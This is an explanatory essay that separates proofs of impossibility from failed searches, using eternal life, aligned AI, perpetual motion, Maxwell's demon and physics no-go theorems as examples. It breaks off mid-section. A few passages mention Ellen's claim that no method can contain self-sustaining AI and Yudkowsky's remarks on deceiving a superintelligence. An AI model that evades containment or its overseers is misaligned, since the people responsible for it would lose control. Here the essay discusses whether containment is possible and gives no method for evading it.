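# What Physics Forbids and What Is Only Hard to Build: Two Kinds of Impossibility Argument

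## What people mean when they call something impossible

People who call a goal impossible mean that nobody can reach it, but their grounds for saying so differ. A mathematician may have proved that the goal contradicts itself, a physicist may have shown that it would break a law of nature, and an engineer may have looked for a way and found none. Philosophers study these differences under the heading of modality, which covers what can be, must be and cannot be. The differences also matter in practice, because anyone choosing what to work on should respond differently to a proof than to a failed search.

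Eternal life and friendly AI are two goals that people often call impossible. Eternal life means existing without end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term "friendly AI" for an AI more capable than humans that reliably acts for their good; later work mostly says "aligned AI". If a law of nature rules out either goal, researchers should drop it or restate it as something the law allows. If "impossible" means only that nobody has found a way, researchers already know that and can reasonably keep working. For friendly AI, the difference matters beyond researchers' careers, because a society convinced that nobody can make a superhuman AI safe has a reason not to build one.

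### Four kinds of "cannot"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten claims about what cannot happen. Among them are that nothing can travel faster than light, that one cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, and that you cannot leave the palace (the doors are locked), castle while your king is in check, or start a cover letter with "hey guys". Each claim is true in some sense of "cannot", but the senses differ, so a person can accept a claim in one sense and reject it in another. In the entry's example, Caesar says he could have left the palace because the doors were unlocked, and Cleopatra replies that he could not have because he had promised to meet her there. Both are right because they mean different things by "could", and two people who disagree about whether a goal is impossible may also both be right.

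A goal is mathematically impossible if it contradicts stated axioms, so it cannot be achieved in any world where those axioms hold. No technique would let someone share seven unbroken eggs equally between two people. Philosophers class this among the strictest kinds of impossibility. The entry gives a definition from the philosopher Kit Fine, on which a proposition is mathematically necessary if it is a truth of mathematics and also holds in every possible world, meaning every complete way that things could have been.

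Something is physically impossible if it conflicts with the laws of nature, regardless of what anyone knows or can build. Nobody on Earth can talk by telephone with a friend on the Moon without waiting about two and a half seconds for each reply, because light takes that long to make the round trip and no signal travels faster. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of impossibility is weaker than the kind in the egg example. Contingentists hold that the laws could have been different, so that in some possible world the friend answers at once. Necessitarians such as Sydney Shoemaker hold that a property's causal powers are essential to it. On their view, someone who imagines massive bodies disobeying the law of gravitation has really imagined bodies with a different property, called "schmass" in the literature.

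That dispute makes no difference to someone deciding what to build, since the actual laws apply either way. How people learn the laws matters more. Both camps accept that people learn them from observation, so a claim of physical impossibility can be wrong in a way that the claim about the eggs cannot, because physicists may have the law wrong or may have misjudged what it covers.

The flight from London to New York is an example of practical impossibility. No law of physics forbids it, and astronauts in low orbit cover the same distance in about twelve minutes, but it can't be done within the stated time and with the stated resources. Changing the time or the resources can change whether a task is possible. In *What are your impossible problems?*, a discussion that Raemon started on the forum LessWrong, a contributor gave the example of finding a Ming vase. Finding one by tomorrow is impossible,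 finding one within a month might be possible, and ten years would probably be enough.

That leaves the goals that no known method can reach. Another contributor to the discussion had lost memory and problem-solving ability after drowning, and wanted them back. As this person understood the field, brain implants aim mostly at physical control, and longevity research has done more to prevent such losses than to reverse them. Unlike people talking about the eggs, this contributor said they would be happy to learn they were wrong.

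The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general way to define one kind of necessity in terms of another, by calling something necessary relative to a set of propositions if the set guarantees it. Mathematical, physical and practical impossibility all fit this definition. The set contains the axioms for mathematical impossibility, the laws of nature for physical impossibility, and the laws together with the deadline and available equipment for practical impossibility. In each case, the set guarantees that the goal fails. "No known method" does not fit, because nothing in it guarantees failure. It falls short even of epistemic necessity, as when a detective says that Fred cannot be the killer. Epistemic necessity requires that a person's evidence plus ideal reasoning rule out the alternative, and an unsuccessful search by ordinary reasoners does not rule out a method.

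Having no known method for doing something doesn't mean that one can be found. Geometers spent some two thousand years looking for a way to trisect any angle with straightedge and compass before Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that none exists. The task was mathematically impossible all along, but until then they knew only that they had no method.

### Yudkowsky's distinction and the "very hard" objection

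Yudkowsky (2008) distinguishes two senses of "impossible" in *On Doing the Impossible*. The first refers to a mathematical proof "conditional on specified axioms", and the second means "I can't see any way to do that." The first sense includes physical impossibility, because a law of nature can serve as an axiom. His example is that people who understand gears can prove that no arrangement of them obeying known physics makes a perpetual motion machine. He admits that all his own past uses of the word had been in the second sense.

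His explanation of how the other sort arises is amateur psychology, but plausible. A newcomer to a field cannot think of a way to solve a problem, so it seems impossible, when in fact the newcomer does not yet understand the field. After a year or two of study, the problem may seem much less difficult, if the student has the ability and does not get stuck on an approach that leads nowhere. People who have already declared the problem impossible do not put in that time, so they never find out whether their view would change.

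He offers his own history as evidence. In 1998 he thought that building a self-improving AI would take "a Manhattan Project and thirty years", and told a prospective backer so. A year or two later he thought that a small organisation could start the work through open-source software, a strategy he came to regard as entirely wrong. Friendly AI was not on his list of things to do then, because deceiving a superintelligence about the right course of action seemed obviously impossible, and useless too. Later he took the problem up as one that was "merely extremely difficult". He had also written off a precise understanding of intelligence as impossible, and later added it to his list. Individual problems came to look easier, but the total amount of work went up because he was now taking on the hardest parts, which he had earlier excused himself from.

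He describes a change in how hard the problem looked to one person. This is decent evidence that beginners are unreliable when they call something impossible, but hardly any evidence that friendly AI can exist, and he does not claim that it is. In 2008 he had neither built one nor shown that anyone could, and a problem can look easier to a student who has misunderstood it. He warns that people who risk years of their lives on such problems can fail, and that most of them should stick to the possible.

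He also warns against practicing on perpetual motion or on building a star from scratch. In the terms used above, the first is physically impossible and the second practically so. Physicists know roughly how a star burns, so they know that building one would be an enormous job. Study can clear up confusion, but little confusion remains about either problem. He recommends that the few who should try at all choose problems that still confuse people, because nobody can tell how much work will remain once the confusion is gone.

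On 8 October 2008 Yudkowsky published a follow-up, *Shut up and do the impossible!* One reader questioned what anyone gains from a category of things that are impossible but not mathematically impossible, and asked whether it differs in some subtle way from "very hard". The reader granted that "Shut up and do the very hard" doesn't sound as good, which is part of the complaint, because the word "impossible" may add nothing except a grander sound.

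The same dispute came up years later under Raemon's post *What are the skills for communicating “impossible problems can be defeated”*. A critic objected that the title is literally false, since "impossible" means that nobody can do the thing, and that people who claim to have done the impossible are claiming a status they would not get by saying "I did something really hard." Raemon conceded that the problems only seem impossible, but argued that people need separate mental habits for "hard" and "impossible" because listing the reasons a task is hard and then the reasons it is impossible produces two rather different lists, which lead to different solutions. Raemon had modest cases in mind, such as workshop students who spend an hour on a physics puzzle, get it wrong, and insist that they could never have solved it.

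One participant in *What are your impossible problems?* estimated that, among ideas they had wanted to pursue but flinched away from, their feeling that something was impossible was right about half the time. That figure is one person's recollection and can't be applied to eternal life.

Another participant came closer to explaining how the labels differ. Learning the mandolin is very hard, but practice reliably improves the odds, whereas no amount of persistence makes it near certain that someone will earn a full-time living from feature films. Another reason to keep "no known method" separate from "very hard" is that "very hard" implies the goal can be reached with enough effort, which nobody has established when nobody can describe a method. The reader's objection is a reason not to call such goals "impossible", but it doesn't show that "very hard" is a better name.

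### Eternal life, friendly AI and the size of the goal

A verdict of impossibility also depends on what exactly the goal is, and both examples hide more than one. "Immortality" is the worse offender. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher (transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, ageing among them), says that he has avoided the word for some 25 years. In *Transhumanism does not require immortality*, More separates three conditions that people use it for:

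- Biological immortality is the absence of ageing, or repair that keeps pace with it. The jellyfish *Turritopsis dohrnii* has it, and More thinks that people can probably get it too, given time and research.
- Superimmortality means never having to die, because one is practically invulnerable or keeps backups of one's personality in several places. More calls it debatable whether anyone can get all the way there, and the backup route works only if a restored copy would be the same person.
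- Hyperimmortality means being unable to die, even if one wants to. More regards it as a nightmare.

Biologists may call an organism biologically immortal when its yearly risk of death merely stops rising. As More points out, that risk might stop at 50%, which would give the organism about a one in a thousand chance of living another ten years.

Rosa Rantanen argues in *Considerable Life Extension versus Immortality* that people who stopped ageing would not be immortal, because they would still die of disease, accidents, famine, suicide and homicide. Rantanen objects that ethicists conflate not ageing with immortality without noticing. Leon Kass, for instance, argued against extending life on the ground that immortals cannot be noble because they have no life to sacrifice, but someone who merely does not age still has one. The philosopher John Martin Fischer draws the same distinction with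 the terms "medical immortality" and "true immortality", which differ, according to the podcast Mortality Matters, in the sources of harm to which a person remains vulnerable.

The two goals are far apart, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a person who does not age has a chance p of dying in any given year. The chance of surviving n years is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in ten thousand, the person has about a 90% chance of reaching 1,000 years, but less than one chance in 20,000 of reaching 100,000. For any fixed p above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero as n grows. A person could have a chance of living for ever only if the yearly risk fell fast enough for its sum over the whole future to be finite.

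A goal is absolute if it allows no chance of failure or has no end date, so eternal life is an absolute goal. Living for 1,000 years is a bounded goal once someone also states how likely success must be, such as nine in ten. An argument that rules out the absolute goal may not rule out the bounded one.

Friendly AI can likewise be an absolute goal or a bounded one. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early source of the term, Yudkowsky set out the design features and cognitive architecture he thought a benevolent AI requires. Years later, in *Friendly AI*, he called it an old term for an advanced AI successfully aligned with some idealised version of humane values. The Alignment Forum's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* defines it as a superintelligence that produces good outcomes rather than harmful ones, and dates the switch to the term "AI alignment" from around 2015. None of these definitions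 states how reliable the AI must be, or for how long. In a 2024 remark that opens *Designing for perpetual control*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy speaks of a safety device that "will always guarantee" that each new version of a self-modifying system is as safe as the last. That is an absolute goal, whereas keeping the risk of catastrophe below one in a million over the next century would be a bounded one.

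Some people have argued for choosing the bounded goal. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, compares a 10% chance of achieving complete safety with a 40% chance of achieving "a 40% promise of safety". If that promise means a 40% probability that things go well, the less ambitious plan succeeds 16% of the time and the more ambitious one 10%. The figures are invented, but they show how aiming for complete safety can make a good outcome less likely. *How to Tell the Hard From the Impossible* gives programmers similar advice. When a client asks for something impossible, they should find a solution that is merely hard and gives the client most of what they wanted. This works only if the client can do without the part that is dropped, and someone who wants never to die would not get most of what they want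 by living a thousand years.

People disagree about whether to treat proofs of impossibility separately from failed searches, and about what follows for the two goals. Yudkowsky holds that only a proof from axioms is evidence about the goal itself, and that failing to see a way to reach it is evidence about you. The reader who objected holds that anything no proof rules out is just very hard. The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. Remmelt Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, maintains that no method can safely contain AI that sustains itself and keeps learning, and elsewhere likens aligned AI to a perpetual motion machine. Others treat a claim of impossibility as a forecast like any other, and ask how often such forecasts have come true.

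## How a law of physics rules out a machine

Yudkowsky uses the perpetual motion machine as his example of a provable impossibility, and Ellen compares aligned AI to one. Physicists reject such machines without examining them. That would be closed-minded with most inventions, but a short argument from two laws about energy and heat shows that these machines can't work.

### Two laws and two machines

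Energy takes many forms, including motion, height, heat and chemical fuel, and physicists can calculate an amount for each. A falling weight loses energy of height and gains energy of motion. When it hits the floor, both warm up slightly. According to the law of energy conservation, the total energy stays constant in a closed system, which neither energy nor matter enters or leaves. When heat is included in the total, this law is also called the first law of thermodynamics.

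A perpetual motion machine of the first kind would do work forever without fuel. In the twelfth century the Indian mathematician Bhaskara II described a wheel that he thought would never stop, and later inventors hung weights on hinged arms so that one side of the wheel always seemed heavier. These designs fail because lifting a weight takes as much energy as it releases when it falls, about 9.8 joules per metre for a one-kilogram weight. After a full turn every weight is back at its old height, so gravity has added no energy, while friction in the bearings has turned some of the motion into heat.

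Energy conservation would still allow a ship that takes in seawater, runs its propellers on the water's heat and drops ice over the stern. Cooling a kilogram of water by one degree releases about 4,200 joules, enough to lift that kilogram more than 400 metres. The ship would be a perpetual motion machine of the second kind, which turns the heat of its surroundings into work with nothing colder to discharge heat into. The second law of thermodynamics rules out such machines.

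Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a closed system does not fall. The molecules in a glass of water at a given temperature and volume could be arranged in an enormous number of ways. *Physical significance of entropy or of the second law* (Klein, 1910) follows Ludwig Boltzmann and Max Planck in defining entropy as the logarithm of that number. In modern units, entropy is this logarithm times Boltzmann's constant k, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A body that takes in heat Q at temperature T gains entropy Q/T.

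Yudkowsky explains much of the reason with a toy example in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Suppose a system has two parts, X with eight possible states and Y with four. X starts in its first state and Y may start in any of its four, so the system has four possible starting points. The laws of motion take different starting points to different end points, so there must also be four possible end points. A process can therefore bring Y into one definite state only if X could end up in any of four states. A refrigerator does the same on a large scale, narrowing the possible states of the food and widening those of the kitchen air.

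To lower the total entropy, a process would have to take all four starting points to one end point. Liouville's theorem, a result in mechanics, shows that no process obeying the known laws of motion can do that. In fact, it shows that the number of possibilities stays constant. Entropy appears to rise because the possibilities become so tangled that describing the system by its temperature and pressure means counting many extra ones.

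### From the law to the machine

The case against both machines has four steps:

1. In every closed system the total energy stays constant and the total entropy does not fall.
2. A machine plus everything it exchanges energy or matter with is a closed system.
3. A machine of the first kind would raise the total energy. A machine of the second kind would take heat Q from surroundings at temperature T, lowering their entropy by Q/T, and turn all of it into work, which carries no entropy, so the total would fall.
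4. Therefore neither machine can exist.

No step depends on gears, magnets or fluids, so nobody needs to inspect the blueprint. The first step covers unfamiliar designs because energy is conserved in each interaction between particles, so even a trillion interactions add nothing to the total. As Yudkowsky points out, an inventor who claims otherwise must be able to explain how at least one wheel breaks the laws of physics. A complicated drawing only makes the faulty wheel harder to find.

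The same reasoning sets a numerical limit on the efficiency of ordinary engines. An engine takes heat Qh from a hot source at temperature Th, turns part of it into work, and discharges the rest, Qc, into something colder at Tc. The source loses entropy Qh/Th and the cold side gains Qc/Tc. Since the engine returns to its starting state in each cycle, total entropy would fall unless Qc were at least Qh × Tc/Th. The largest share of the heat that can become work is therefore 1 − Tc/Th. This is called the Carnot limit, after the French engineer Sadi Carnot, who showed in 1824 that such a ceiling exists. Between 600 K and 300 K, the limit is 1 − 300/600, or 50%. It is zero when the two temperatures are equal, as they are for the ship.

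Suppose an inventor offers an engine that is 60% efficient between those temperatures. It takes 1,000 joules from the hot side, does 600 joules of work and discharges 400 joules to the cold side. If 500 joules of that work drive an ideal engine backwards, as a heat pump, the pump takes 500 joules from the cold side and returns 1,000 to the hot side. The hot side is back where it began, the cold side has lost 100 joules, and 100 joules of work are left over. Together, the two engines make a perpetual motion machine of the second kind. A physicist who knows only the two temperatures and the claimed 60% can therefore reject the inventor's engine.

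An unsuccessful search rules out less than a law of physics does. The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual motion proposals in 1775, some seventy years before physicists formulated energy conservation in general form. Its members had seen many designs fail and had good mechanical arguments against wheels and weights, but they could not have calculated the limits of a heat engine. According to *Goedel and Physics*, engineers fully lost their attachment to the quest only in the nineteenth century, once physicists had worked out the consequences of the laws of thermodynamics. Failed designs are evidence against similar designs, but the next inventor can always reply that this one is different. That reply does not answer the four-step argument, which applies to the new design too.

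### Maxwell's demon

The best-known attempt to get round the second law is a thought experiment by James Clerk Maxwell. Weinstein (2022), in *Maxwell's demon and impossibility statements*, traces it to a letter of December 1867, in which Maxwell told his colleague Peter Guthrie Tait that he wanted "to pick a hole" in the law. Maxwell imagined a gas in two compartments with a tiny door between them. A small, quick being watches the molecules and opens the door so that fast ones collect on one side and slow ones on the other. One side heats up and the other cools, although the being does no work on the gas, and an engine could then run on the temperature difference. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, called the being a demon.

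Replacing the demon with a simple mechanism does not work. The Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski considered a spring-loaded trapdoor that molecules can push open from one side only. A door light enough for a molecule to move also shakes with heat. Once it is as warm as the gas, it flaps open at random, and molecules pass through it equally often in both directions.

The clearest example of an intelligent demon is a simplified version that the physicist Leo Szilard devised, with a single molecule in a box at temperature T. The demon slides a partition into the middle, finds out which half contains the molecule, and lets the molecule push the partition outward until it has the whole box again. The molecule does work kT ln 2 on the partition and draws the same amount of heat from the surroundings. The factor ln 2, about 0.69, comes from the doubling of the volume. The demon has now turned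 heat into work, but its memory holds one bit, "left" or "right", which it has to clear before the next round.

Clearing a bit takes two possible states to one, as in the toy example. The memory loses entropy k ln 2, so its surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, this means the memory gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer identified this minimum in 1961. At 300 K it is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This equals the work the demon extracted from the molecule, so the demon can produce no net work.

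The demon could delay using energy to erase its memory by keeping everything it records. To lift a kilogram by one metre, though, it would have to store some 3.4 × 10²¹ bits, more than 400 million terabytes, and once its memory was full it would have to stop or start erasing. Advance knowledge doesn't break the second law either. Yudkowsky notes that a demon that already knew the position and speed of every molecule could extract work from the gas. It would use up the match between its memory and the gas, much as a motor uses up a battery.

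Léon Brillouin argued in 1951 that the demon needs light to see the molecules, and that using this light increases entropy. Charles Bennett answered in 1982 that a demon can in principle acquire its information reversibly, without increasing entropy, and that the irreversible step is discarding the information. *The No Cloning Theorem versus the Second Law of Thermodynamics* sets out this argument in terms of computation. In 2012, Antoine Bérut and colleagues published the experiment most often cited for Landauer's minimum; *The ultimate physical limits to reversibility* (2016) is one of the papers that cites it. They used a microscopic bead in a laser trap with two resting places as a one-bit memory. As they erased it more slowly, the average heat released fell towards kT ln 2.

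The dispute continues. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes the cost to measurement again, but on that account the demon would still fail. Weinstein reports two more fundamental criticisms. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton deny that Landauer and Bennett's account can reliably defeat the demon. They consider it circular to derive the entropy cost of erasure from the second law and then use that cost to defend the law. Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker go further, arguing that a demon is compatible with all the known principles of mechanics and that the second law is therefore not universally valid.

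The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who offers the minimum heat released by erasure as independent proof of the second law. It is weaker against the derivation from Liouville's theorem, which starts from the laws of motion, though critics can still question the step from counting states to heat. If Hemmo and Shenker are right, the ban on perpetual motion machines of the second kind is weaker than the ban on those of the first, but nobody has yet used their argument to build a device that does net work.

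### Whittaker's postulates of impotence

The mathematician and historian of science E. T. Whittaker called laws that state what nobody can do "postulates of impotence". Under his definition, quoted in *No-way physics* (Crease 2007), such a postulate expresses a "conviction" that people's attempts to do something, "however made", must fail. The definition mentions no measurement and contains no equation. Because the postulate covers attempts "however made", physicists can rule out a machine that would violate it without examining the machine's design.

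In a 1952 article, Whittaker listed six of these postulates, including the impossibility of both kinds of perpetual motion, of detecting a system's uniform motion from inside it, and of measuring a particle's position and momentum precisely at the same time. He regarded thermodynamics as a set of deductions from its postulates and thought that all of physics might one day follow from such statements, as geometry follows from Euclid's axioms. Einstein had similarly described thermodynamics as working out what must hold given that perpetual motion is impossible, and had compared relativity with it, in a passage that Rosinger quotes in *Theories of Physics and Impossibilities*.

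Constructor theory, which Deutsch began, still uses this idea. It states physical laws in terms of which tasks are possible. *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) uses "law of impotence" for a law under which some task is possible but its reverse is not. For instance, stirring can warm a bucket of water, but no machine can cool the water again and deliver the heat as work with no other effect.

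*Belief and Faith in Science* (1971), a polemic by a psychologist who signed as "Observer", calls Whittaker's postulates a case of faith in authority and accuses him of ignoring the observers whose work led to such conclusions. Whittaker invited this criticism by using "conviction", an odd word for a law of physics. But McConnell (1958), in *Whittaker's correlation of physics and philosophy*, reports that Whittaker took the postulates to be convictions formed through countless experiments, and disagreed with the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who thought the fundamental laws wholly subjective. Eddington had also tried to deduce the constants of physics from qualitative statements of this kind. He got exactly 137 for the reciprocal of the fine-structure constant, which has a measured value of about 137.036.

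McConnell answers the charge of faith by saying that the postulate comes from experience. That experience includes more than failed machines, which alone would make the postulate only a summary of a long failed search. Physicists have also used the ban to predict how nature behaves. In 1849 the engineer James Thomson reasoned that freezing water expands and can lift a load, so if it still froze at 0 °C under pressure, one could get work out of it with no difference in temperature. To prevent that, the freezing point had to drop by about 0.0075 °C for each extra atmosphere, a figure that no record of failed machines could have supplied. Thomson's brother William, who later named Maxwell's demon, measured the drop the following year and found very nearly the predicted amount.

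### What the argument depends on

The argument holds only if the system is really closed, and most apparent exceptions involve systems that are not. Some clocks run for years without winding because they draw energy from small changes in air pressure or temperature. A living body takes in food and gives off heat, so the second law alone does not rule out stopping ageing.

A more awkward case came up in 1903, when Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium gives off enough heat to melt its own weight of ice in about an hour, with no visible fuel. The heat came from a previously unknown store of energy inside the atom, which takes about 1,600 years to fall by half. A physicist in 1890 who cited energy conservation to dismiss a report of a metal that stays warm for centuries would have been wrong, even though the law holds, because he didn't know about this store. The law limits a device's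 output to the energy available to it, so anyone using the law to rule out a strange device has to know what energy is available.

The second law also holds only statistically, and Maxwell invented his demon to show this. Josef Loschmidt pointed out that the laws of motion work equally well backwards, so for every process in which entropy rises there is a reversed one in which it falls. Weinstein recounts Boltzmann's reply that the starting conditions for such a fall exist but are extraordinarily rare. With 100 molecules in a box, the chance of finding them all in the left half is about one in 10³⁰. The chance that entropy drops by an amount ΔS is roughly e^(−ΔS/k), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Turning one joule of heat at 300 K into work would lower entropy by 1/300 of a joule per kelvin, and the odds against that are a number with about 10²⁰ digits.

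Henri Poincaré remarked that a bounded mechanical system eventually returns close to its starting state, so one could do without the demon and simply have "a little patience". Boltzmann answered that the wait would far exceed the age of the universe. Waiting would not produce a machine anyway, because a machine has to deliver work on demand. A device that watched for chance drops in entropy and used them would be another demon, with a memory to clear. Ernst Zermelo noticed that the rarity argument works equally well backwards in time, and so implies that entropy was higher in the past too. To explain why entropy rises towards the future, Boltzmann had to add the assumption that the universe is in a very improbable state, which does not follow from the laws of motion.

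Finally, the argument holds only if the laws are true. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that energy is conserved if the laws of nature stay the same over time, so a machine of the first kind would need an interaction whose laws change. In an expanding universe, total energy is not even well defined in general, but that does not help anyone build such a machine in a laboratory. Physicists have seriously considered giving up energy conservation. In the 1920s, electrons from certain radioactive atoms came out with less energy than conservation required, and Niels Bohr was willing to accept that the law fails for individual atoms. Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle carried off the missing energy, and experimenters detected this particle, the neutrino, in 1956.

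For the second law, the discovery would have to be a process that takes many states to few without spreading anything else out, or a working demon of Hemmo and Shenker's kind. It also matters which version of the second law someone means. Uffink (2018), in *Bluff your way in the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, compares versions from Carnot's to recent axiomatic ones and finds that their implications about the direction of time differ a good deal. The case against the machine requires only Planck's version, that no engine working in a cycle can lift a weight and cool a single heat source with no other effect. Planck chose this starting point partly because of what would follow if it were wrong. In a passage reproduced in *Realization of Maxwell's Hypothesis*, he wrote that anyone who found a phenomenon contradicting the second law could use it to build such an engine, which would be "the most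 profitable engine ever made".

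## Why some impossibility proofs fail

The argument against perpetual motion starts from laws that physicists have tested for well over a century. Other proofs are just as rigorous but start from assumptions that nobody has tested, or that their authors made without noticing. A "no-go theorem" is a proof that a goal conflicts with a stated set of assumptions. According to *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review of these theorems, physicists who accept such a theorem must abandon at least one of its assumptions. They must decide separately which one to abandon, and they have sometimes chosen badly.

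### What goes into a no-go theorem

Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, divides these proofs into five elements:

- The goal is what someone hopes to achieve, such as a theory that predicts every measurement exactly.
- The physical assumptions are claims about the world, for instance that no signal travels faster than light.
- The mathematics is the set of structures that represent those claims.
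- The framework is the setting of the proof, which may be pure mathematics, a particular physical theory or a simplified model.
- The background assumptions are well-supported claims that the proof does not start from but that reaching the goal would violate.

An impossibility theorem shows that a goal is incompatible with a particular combination of physical assumptions, mathematics and framework. Someone who accepts the theorem can give up the goal, but can also give up a physical assumption, change the mathematics or move to another framework. Physicists usually give up the goal, because nobody has established it, while the rest looks like confirmed physics. Dardashti thinks this habit has stopped whole research programmes without good reason.

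The mathematical structure that a proof assumes gets the least scrutiny, although the evidence for it is often the weakest. An experiment can show that a structure is too limited to describe something, but it cannot show that no richer structure would do better. Dardashti therefore recommends treating no-go theorems "at first" as "go theorems", which researchers can use to decide where to look for a way round. If every alternative they try leads to problems, the case that the goal is impossible becomes stronger.

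Purely mathematical impossibility proofs are harder to get around by dropping an assumption. Wantzel's proof that some angles cannot be trisected assumes a straightedge and compass, but those tools are part of the task, so dropping them changes the task. Anyone who allows a ruler with two marks on it can trisect any angle, by a method that goes back to Archimedes. In physics, the assumptions are seldom part of the goal, and people are usually happy to reach the goal in a way the proof does not cover.

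### Von Neumann and hidden variables

Quantum mechanics mostly predicts probabilities. It gives the chance that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, but not when it will decay. Some physicists suspected that further facts about the atom, called hidden variables, determine when it decays. They had a precedent in the physics of gases, where the unseen motions of molecules explain the statistics. Dieks (2018) points out in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* that the mathematician John von Neumann mentioned this precedent in his 1932 book on quantum mechanics. In the same book, von Neumann gave a proof that many physicists took to rule out hidden variables for good.

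*Homer nodded* (Mermin and Schack, 2018) lists von Neumann's four assumptions. Two of them link physics to mathematics. Each measurable quantity corresponds to an operator, an object from which physicists calculate the possible results, and a sum of quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators. The other two are that every quantity has an average over a large collection of systems, and that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. From these four assumptions, von Neumann derived the standard quantum formula for averages. Under that formula, no collection of systems gives a single fixed result for every quantity. A collection of systems with identical hidden variables would do this, so hidden variables conflict with the four assumptions.

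The weak point is the rule that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This is obvious for quantities that can be measured together, such as the rent and the food bill of each household in a town. But nobody can measure a particle's position and momentum together, so measuring a sum of such quantities takes a separate experiment. For example, the energy of an electron in an atom is the sum of one term that depends on momentum and another that depends on position. Physicists work out this energy from the frequencies of light that the atom emits, as von Neumann himself remarked, instead of measuring the two terms and adding them.

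John Bell used the example of electron spin, which is +1 or −1, in suitable units, when measured along any direction. A physicist can measure the sum of the spins along two perpendicular directions, x and y, by measuring the spin along the diagonal between them and multiplying by √2, so the result is always about +1.41 or −1.41. If hidden variables gave one electron definite values for all three quantities, the x and y values could not add up to the value of the sum, because two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to −2, 0 or 2.

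The averages over many electrons can still obey the addition rule. Suppose every electron in a collection has spin +1 along x. Their spins along y average zero, so the sum should average 1. The diagonal measurement gives +1.41 about 85% of the time and −1.41 otherwise, which averages 1. A hidden-variable theory has to reproduce that average for the whole collection, but it does not have to satisfy von Neumann's stronger requirement that the rule hold for each electron.

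The philosopher Grete Hermann made this objection in 1935, writing that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption". She argued that quantum mechanics guarantees that averages add for collections described by a quantum state, but not for subgroups selected by a newly discovered feature. Requiring the rule to hold for those subgroups amounts to assuming that no such feature exists, which is what von Neumann set out to prove. She added that the success of the quantum formalism so far is no reason to think that undiscovered laws have the same mathematical structure. Mermin and Schack support her main objection but say they cannot follow the end of her discussion. Her remark about undiscovered laws still seems sound, and it anticipates Dardashti's worry about mathematics by about 85 years.

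According to Mermin's *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (1993), physicists seem to have entirely ignored Grete Hermann's objection to von Neumann's proof against hidden variables. In 1963 Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron still described the proof as an "early and rather decisive answer", although David Bohm had published a counterexample in 1952. In Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions and are guided by a wave, and the predictions match those of quantum mechanics. Louis de Broglie had presented an early version in 1927, five years before the proof appeared. John Bell, who later called the proof "not merely false but foolish", repeated Hermann's objection in 1966 without knowing of her work, and this time physicists took notice.

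In *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, Bub (2010) considers this criticism unfair. On his reading, the rule about averages defines what it means to add quantities that cannot be measured together, so it cannot be false. A hidden-variable theory must then give up the link between quantities and operators, as Bohm's theory does. In one of Bohm's examples, a particle in a sealed box is at rest, yet measuring its momentum gives a nonzero value because the measurement changes the wave and sets the particle moving. Bub concludes that von Neumann excluded only theories in which the quantities that quantum mechanics represents by operators already have the values that measurements reveal. Dieks agrees, and notes that von Neumann's introduction claims only a conflict with certain basic postulates of quantum mechanics.

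Mermin and Schack answer that von Neumann's rule for adding operators already defines the sums. The rule about averages is then a real assumption, and it can fail. Their answer is convincing, although von Neumann made his proof harder to defend by writing that hidden variables would require "the present system of quantum mechanics" to be "objectively false". That claim is hard to reconcile with Bohm's theory, which makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics. Both sides accept that Bohm's theory is possible, but they disagree about which of the four assumptions it gives up.

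Bell also tried to repair the proof by requiring averages to add only for quantities that can be measured together. With a different argument, he could still exclude a large class of hidden-variable theories. He then criticised his own version for assuming that a measurement's result does not depend on what else is measured at the same time.

### The theorem that supersymmetry evaded

A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics the same. Some involve space and time. For example, an experiment gives the same result in another town or on a train moving at a steady speed. Others, called internal symmetries, exchange types of particle. The strong nuclear force, for instance, acts almost identically on protons and neutrons.

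In the early 1960s physicists looked for hybrid symmetries that would mix internal symmetries with those of space and time. Dardashti gives two of their reasons. First, the internal symmetry between protons and neutrons implies that they have equal masses, but the neutron is about 0.1% heavier, and a hybrid might have explained the difference. Second, a hybrid could place particles with different spins in one family. Mandula (2015), in *Coleman-Mandula theorem*, recalls that one such scheme was strikingly successful at sorting the known particles. It grouped protons, neutrons and their heavier relatives into a family of 56 states. But the scheme ignored relativity, and nobody managed to make a version that included it.

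In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time cannot be combined with the internal symmetries of particles, except by keeping the two independent. They assumed that relativity holds, that only finitely many types of particle lie below any given mass, that particles scatter off one another, and that scattering varies smoothly with energy and angle. They also needed a fifth assumption, which they called "both technical and ugly".

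The physicist Edward Witten later explained the result more simply. When two particles collide and bounce apart, the conservation of energy and momentum fixes everything except the angle at which they leave. A hybrid symmetry would add another conservation law connected with motion, which would allow the particles to leave only at certain angles, but real particles leave over a continuous range.

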